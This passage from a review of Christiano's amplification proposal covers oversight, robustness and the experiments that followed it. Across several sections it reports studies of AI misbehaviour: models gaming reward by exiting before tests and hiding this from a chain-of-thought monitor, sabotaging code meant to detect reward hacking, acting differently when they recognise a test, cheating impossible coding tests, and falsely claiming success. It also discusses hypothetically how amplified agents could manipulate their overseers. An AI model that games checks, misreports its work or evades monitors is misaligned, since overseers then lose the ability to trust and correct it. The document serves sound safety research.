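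Verification would replace the search with a proof that no input leads to bad behaviour. Proofs about large networks are extremely hard, and nobody can formally define "malign". Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model of the overseer as the definition. Rohin Shah objected that verification might have to consult this model far more often than training does. Christiano thought the overhead might stay low if the property being verified is easy to satisfy, for instance if every agent has an acceptable one close to it.

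Interpretability, which Christiano called transparency, is the study of what a network computes internally. Anthropic's alignment researchers (2025) described the aim as checking whether a model gives its answers "for the right reason". Christiano argued that this might work on malign failures because they take intelligence, and training only builds intelligence in parts of the network that do something useful on the training data. The parts behind a malign failure should therefore be active during training, where an overseer can study them, even if the failure's trigger never appears. This is probably the best argument in the debate for optimism about robustness, though it doesn't include a way to recognise those parts.

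He also warned about using interpretability to train failures away, because many rounds of this may remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. If unreliable tools revealed one potential catastrophe, he would treat it as a near miss and rework the whole project. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, was more worried about waiting until after training to apply such tools. He doubted they would catch a model actively trying to trick them, and thought the checks probably had to be part of training, to stop deception from arising. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR AI, gives a reason for caution about that plan: a system is more likely to exploit a helper that supplies its training signal than one that only inspects it.

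### Early tests of robustness

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried adversarial training on a task where failure is easy to recognise. One language model continued stories, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which somebody got injured. Contractors looked for injurious text that the classifier would let through, some of them using a tool that suggested which words to change, and the researchers trained the classifier on these examples. With a strict threshold, the classifier cut injurious continuations of ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

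The method seems to nearly solve the problem on ordinary stories, but the premise concerns other inputs, and on those an attacker still succeeded in under an hour. The task also left out the harder half of Christiano's problem, because any reader can recognise an injury.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded in 2021, has tried to estimate how often a model fails without needing to find an input that makes it fail. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too rare to find by sampling. The center hopes such estimates can expose a model that only pretends to be benign. That model might recognise tests almost perfectly,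 but it should still make an occasional mistake, so its estimated chance of catastrophe should be higher than a benign model's.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea on models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often random text would make a model predict a particular token (a word or part of one), for tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. One method split the model's internal state into two parts, treated them as independent and recombined them, which turned 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. Another, importance sampling, searched for inputs that made the token likely and then corrected its estimate for the bias this introduced. Both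 beat plain sampling, but importance sampling did better. This is disappointing for Christiano's purpose, because importance sampling has to find the bad input, and training a model against its estimates is more or less ordinary adversarial training.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, improved the methods that don't search for inputs. Their method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones and multiplies the probabilities. It was less biased than the older recombination method in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally biased in the two-layer model. When underestimates count as much worse than overestimates, as they should for catastrophes, the older method can still be preferable because it tends to overestimate. These results cover only tiny models and single tokens, which is far from estimating whether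 a frontier system would ever act against its users.

### Reward hacking and test recognition in large models

Results from large models bear more directly on the premise. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied a reasoning model being trained with RL on programming tasks. It learned to pass tests without solving the problem, for example by making the program exit before the tests ran. A weaker model that read its written reasoning caught 95% of these hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. This supports the idea that an overseer needs information about how the agent reached its output, and suggests that the overseer need not be smarter than the agent. But when the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the reward and optimized heavily for it, the model kept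 hacking but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. This is the same problem as in the plagiarism example, and it supports Christiano's warning about training against one's own tools.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model that learned to hack its reward also behaved badly in settings unrelated to its training tasks. They gave the model information about possible hacks and trained it on real coding tasks where the hacks worked. When they then asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Standard safety training on chat conversations fixed its behaviour in chats but not in tasks where it acted as an agent.

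Christiano treated correct rewards and robustness as separate problems, and this experiment suggests that failing at one can cause failure at the other. But when the researchers told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still hacked, and the wider misbehaviour mostly disappeared. This matters because some hacking may be unavoidable. *From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises a 2026 theorem according to which agents with limited resources will always hack some rewards once the environment has enough possible states.

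Evidence that models can recognize tests is a bigger problem for adversarial training. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. So the trigger that Hubinger worried about could be more ordinary than the factors of RSA-2048, such as signs that the model isn't being tested.

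Recognising a test can also change how a model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a wide range of tests unlike the training tasks. The premise requires this kind of robustness, but some of the improvement may not carry over to real use, because the models often remarked that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions.

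Later models may suspect they are being tested in nearly every evaluation. If such a model is just as suspicious during ordinary work, its suspicion can't trigger different behavior there, and might even keep it well behaved. But running more tests of the same kind won't show an overseer how the model behaves when it suspects nothing, since it will probably suspect those tests too. The overseer would have to make the tests indistinguishable from real work, or understand the model well enough to predict what it does when it believes nobody is checking.

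## Whether amplification keeps the system benign

The induction's second premise is that amplifying a benign agent A produces a benign overseer, Hᴬ. Christiano's confidence in this step seems to have varied. In the conclusion of *Capability amplification*, he rated it less tractable than the other research problems he outlined, but by March 2017 his largest technical doubt was about robustness.

### Meta-execution

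Christiano's preferred method of amplification in 2017 was meta-execution. It builds on a simpler idea in which a worker splits a question into parts and passes them to other workers. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, by Ought, a research organisation that worked on Christiano's ideas, gives the example of multiplying 351 by 5,019. The first worker asks for 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019 and gets back 1,505,700 and 250,950. She then asks for the sum of those two numbers and 5,019, and replies 1,761,669. She never does the whole multiplication, and a worker who finds 300 × 5,019 too hard can split that up too.

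Meta-execution asks a team of copies of A what an agent should do on receiving a question, instead of putting the question to A directly. The question's contents are replaced by pointers, labels that a copy can open or pass on unopened. A copy might see only "What is #1 times #2?" and ask another copy whether #1 equals 1 before looking at either number. At each step, a copy can open a pointer, start a new agent, question an agent or give its reply. Each copy has a budget of operations and gives up part of it whenever it asks a question.

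Pointers let the team work on things that no copy could take in at once, such as a book or a list of a million items. They might also make the system safer, because the copies may be able to analyse a text in small, harmless pieces when reading it whole would make A malfunction. But each copy knows very little about what the whole team is doing.

### Aligned parts and the whole

Yudkowsky's first objection in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* was that a system of well-meaning parts may not be well-meaning itself. He borrowed the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where a person who knows only English follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so that the room answers questions in Chinese that the person doesn't understand. Searle used the example to argue that the room doesn't understand Chinese either. Yudkowsky thought that it could, and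 that the person inside then couldn't even express their own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, good people could carry out a harmful program by hand, and their goodness wouldn't help if none of them could tell what the program was doing.

Christiano replied that he thought misalignment came from specific optimization pressures, and that he had never argued that "a system made of aligned neurons is aligned". His plan was to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. The multiplication example seems to meet this condition, because nothing in it searches for an answer that scores well. A team that generated 10,000 plans and kept the one H liked best might not, because plans that exploit H's weaknesses would also be more likely to be chosen.

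Stuart Armstrong described how such a search could arise by accident. Suppose H asks several copies of A for a plan and stops them all as soon as one offers a plan H likes. An agent trained to reproduce this process learns to win H's approval quickly. After a few more rounds, the agents may be extremely good at manipulating H. H can't easily detect this because H relies on the same agents to check.

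Christiano replied with a narrower premise, that benign agents form a benign system if combining them adds no problematic optimization. This is a sensible repair, but it needs a way to tell problematic optimization from the ordinary kind, and he didn't offer one in the exchange. Ought suggested a command that might help by turning the whole tree of questions and answers into data the workers can examine. A worker could then ask whether any step had searched through more than a million possibilities. But Ought also saw a bootstrapping problem, because a team may need the abilities that amplification is supposed to give it before it can reason about such a large computation in small pieces.

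### Workers who live for one day

Yudkowsky then asked how the team could become so capable. He imagined copies of an agent that each run for one day, starting out knowing arithmetic and able to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error (its second derivatives) without writing out the enormous table of them. He chose this example because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design.

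He thought the team could succeed only if the agents carried out steps of a larger program they didn't understand, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would then have no effect on what the program did. If the program were searching for outputs that the agents approved of, he expected it to hack the agents.

Christiano granted that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimization, "and then we're back to square one", but he didn't accept that they had to. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far cognitive work can be broken into parts, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, so he proposed looking for simple tasks on which their predictions would differ. He thought existing systems could do things that seemed even harder to him than the Hessian-free example,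 but he wasn't sure what Yudkowsky would count as harder.

Yudkowsky also questioned Christiano's use of AlphaGo as a model for amplification. AlphaGo used search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trained the network to predict them. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Amplification has no such outside standard, so repeating it can only lead the team to whatever opinion its members would eventually reach. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as they like. He was betting that people would eventually reach good enough answers, even if each had only a short time to think.

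A commenter on Jessica Taylor's post made a related objection. Hearing an argument changes a person's mind in ways that are hard or impossible to put into words. If the system discards, every ten minutes or every day, whatever a worker can't write down, it may not reproduce what one person would conclude after a year of thought. The commenter expected this to matter most on questions with no measurable right answer. Ought acknowledged that some internal state would be lost when different workers handle successive steps, but thought this was probably acceptable if they could leave notes.

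Wei Dai worried that meta-execution could affect the system's motives as well as its abilities. A translator's skill may depend on deep connections in the brain that only whole sentences in context can activate, and a person's understanding of what it means to help someone may work the same way. A worker who sees only "Is #1 equal to 1?" has no chance to use that understanding, so meta-execution may remove the knowledge that was supposed to keep the system benign.

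Christiano answered that an aligned AI has to be competent and help people stay in control while they reflect, but doesn't have to reach the conclusions they would reach after long reflection. This requirement is much easier to meet, and it seems a fair answer to the complaint about a year of thought. It is less convincing against Dai's version, because keeping people in control also depends on understanding them.

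### Whether A has to imitate humans

The possibility of exact imitation interested Yudkowsky more than anything else in amplification. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be just as trustworthy, and a team of such copies might avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. But he thought imitating a person perfectly required more ability than the person had. Imitating Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Go master, well enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating him. Anyone who could train an exact imitation of a human would therefore already have an extremely powerful AI, and would need some other way to make it safe.

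A rougher imitation needs less ability, but its safety depends on how it differs from the person it imitates. Yudkowsky was fairly comfortable with an agent exactly like Christiano but five IQ points less intelligent, but not with one that people merely couldn't distinguish from a human in conversation, since it could have any harmful property that people can't detect.

Christiano agreed that he couldn't rely on perfect imitation, and his argument again rested on avoiding problematic optimization. With good enough solutions to informed oversight and robustness, he hoped to train imperfect agents that would "mess up all over the place" without working against anyone. Amplification would then have to make up for their incompetence. If someone convinced him that either informed oversight or robustness was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

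This objection does little to weaken the 2017 post, whose scheme trains A by reward rather than imitation. But without exact imitation, the good character of the people at the start guarantees nothing about later agents, so the two premises depend on each other.

Christiano also disputed that the process had to start with a dangerous AI. In a 2017 discussion with Yudkowsky, he agreed that a large enough black box would be deadly to the people dealing with it. But he argued that before trying to build an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, people can build one with an IQ of 199, so the gap between the best trusted system and the next one is always small. Buck Shlegeris, another researcher, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that even the first step needs a learner powerful enough to be dangerous. Christiano said that the first step needs only a subhuman AI much like those that already existed, and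 that anyone who thought it would fail should say exactly what such systems couldn't do.

Christiano conceded more on efficiency. One earlier idea was to train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, compare them, and use real humans to identify the dishonest ones. Yudkowsky estimated that this might take 14 million samples, each a day of human thought, and make the system a million times slower. Christiano thought it could take far fewer samples, but he had become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and thought even a tenfold one was "almost totally doomed".

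Yudkowsky concluded that nobody could get an aligned AI this way without already having an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use, because so few proposals dealt directly with any part of the problem.

### Iterated amplification and the experiments of 2018

Christiano finished a PhD in learning theory in 2017 and moved to OpenAI, where, according to Filan (2021), he eventually ran the language model alignment team. By 2018 he was calling the programme iterated amplification. Late that year the Alignment Forum, a website for research discussion, began publishing a sequence of posts under that name. "Benign model-free RL" appeared in the sequence between an overview by Ajeya Cotra and Ought's account of splitting up cognitive work.

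The first experiments appeared in October. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) trained a network, called X, to solve five algorithmic problems without showing it correct answers to the full problems. In one problem, X had to find where one of 64 items would end up after the same shuffle was applied up to 63 times. A decomposer, H, split this question into smaller ones. To find where an item lands after 16 shuffles, H queries X for its position after eight, then for where an item starting from that position lands after eight more.

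At first X answered at random, so H could solve only questions that needed no help. X learned those answers, H used them to solve slightly harder questions, and X then learned those too. To reduce calls to H, a second network learned to predict how H splits questions and combines the answers. The other problems were evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up a function's values over a pattern of inputs, finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and finding which label belongs to a group of connected points.

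X learned all five almost as quickly as a network trained on the correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification used between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H, depending on the problem, so learning how to split a problem took much less data than learning to solve it from examples.

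Two details relate directly to the 2017 post. The system answered H's questions with an average of X's recent versions instead of the current one, because early tests suggested this made training more stable. This resembles Christiano's earlier idea of consulting an old version of A. Errors also built up from level to level. X was always a little less accurate than the amplified system it learned from, and that system was a little less accurate on each deeper level of question because it needed several correct answers from X.

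The experiments didn't test the full 2017 scheme. X learned by supervised learning, not RL, although Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use a learned reward. H was a hand-written program, so the results don't show whether people can split up real problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) confirmed that no human trainer had taken part yet. The experiments also measured only accuracy, on tasks such as tracking a shuffle, where an agent has nothing to gain by lying. The results therefore support the claim that amplification can add capability, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the amplified system stays benign.

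Christiano and colleagues argued that real tasks would split well enough. Their method doesn't need an efficient team, since even a team of copies that does 10% better than one agent gives that agent something to learn from. The copies can work one after another, and they don't have the internal politics of a human office. OpenAI gave the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for the last part, because someone has to understand both kinds of attack to see how they combine.

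### Recursive reward modelling and later versions

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in late 2018, is closer to the 2017 loop because it trains agents by reward. When a task is too hard for people to judge, developers first train simpler agents to help. To train an agent that writes novels, they might train one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check the grammar. People use the assistants' reports to score the novels, and the agent learns from the scores. Leike had already worked with Christiano on learning rewards from human preferences, so the similarity is probably not a coincidence.

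Evan Hubinger's 2020 comparison of 11 proposals shows Christiano's influence more directly. Five of them use amplification by name, and another uses recursive reward modelling. For each proposal, Hubinger asked whether the training objective was good, whether the trained model would pursue it, and whether the method would be competitive in training cost and performance. He treated amplification by imitation and amplification by approval as separate proposals. The approval version, which he combined with relaxed adversarial training, is the closest to Christiano's March 2017 post.

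Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), has a similar structure. It starts from the principle of informed oversight, which holds that people could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always judged correctly whether to endorse it. Amplified oversight pursues this for one output at a time, aiming for feedback as good as a human could give with a full understanding of the AI's reasons and unlimited time to reflect. The main example is debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. A person who can't quickly check a contract of several thousand pages can still judge whether a few lines picked out by a second AI contain a mistake.

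Like Christiano's scheme, DeepMind's plan combines better oversight with separate training for robustness. Rohin Shah had also been discussing Christiano's proposals for years. But the shared term and similar structure don't establish that DeepMind derived its plan from the 2017 post, and the two differ in important ways. Christiano wanted a method that would keep working however powerful the learning became. Shah and colleagues say their approach doesn't need to withstand arbitrarily capable systems, because they expect capabilities to grow without large sudden jumps and plan to revise the methods along the way. They also add monitoring and access controls in case the model turns out to be misaligned anyway.

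Shah and colleagues describe a research agenda with many open problems, and OpenAI's 2018 announcement covers only toy tasks. Neither source describes a laboratory training a leading model with the full loop of amplification, reward learning and robust training.

### How well AI-assisted oversight works

Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. In OpenAI's study of reward hacking, a weaker model caught nearly all the hacks, but in the games run by Engels and colleagues, overseers often lost to stronger agents. Neither result shows whether help from AI will work on questions nobody can check.

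Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute examine a case of that kind in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which cites the 2018 experiments. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe, much as each agent in Christiano's loop helps to judge its successor. They argue that even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research, it may contain errors that reviewers don't notice, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes people can see.

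Models already make errors of this general kind. Bowkis and colleagues report that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but the researchers expect this to change as the work gets harder to verify.

They consider iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate as possible solutions, but think it is unclear whether any of them works for this kind of research. Some of the smaller questions will still need difficult judgement. For example, experts may disagree about how much they can learn about a new model from an experiment on another one, even though this is a smaller question than whether the new model is safe.

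The other difficulty is combining the answers. In the multiplication example, the parts simply add up, but evidence about safety is harder to combine. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance is 20%. A team could therefore answer every smaller question correctly, with the right uncertainty, and still be far too confident about the whole. Bowkis and colleagues don't think existing methods deal with this satisfactorily. They still think splitting up the work is useful where the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is an open question.
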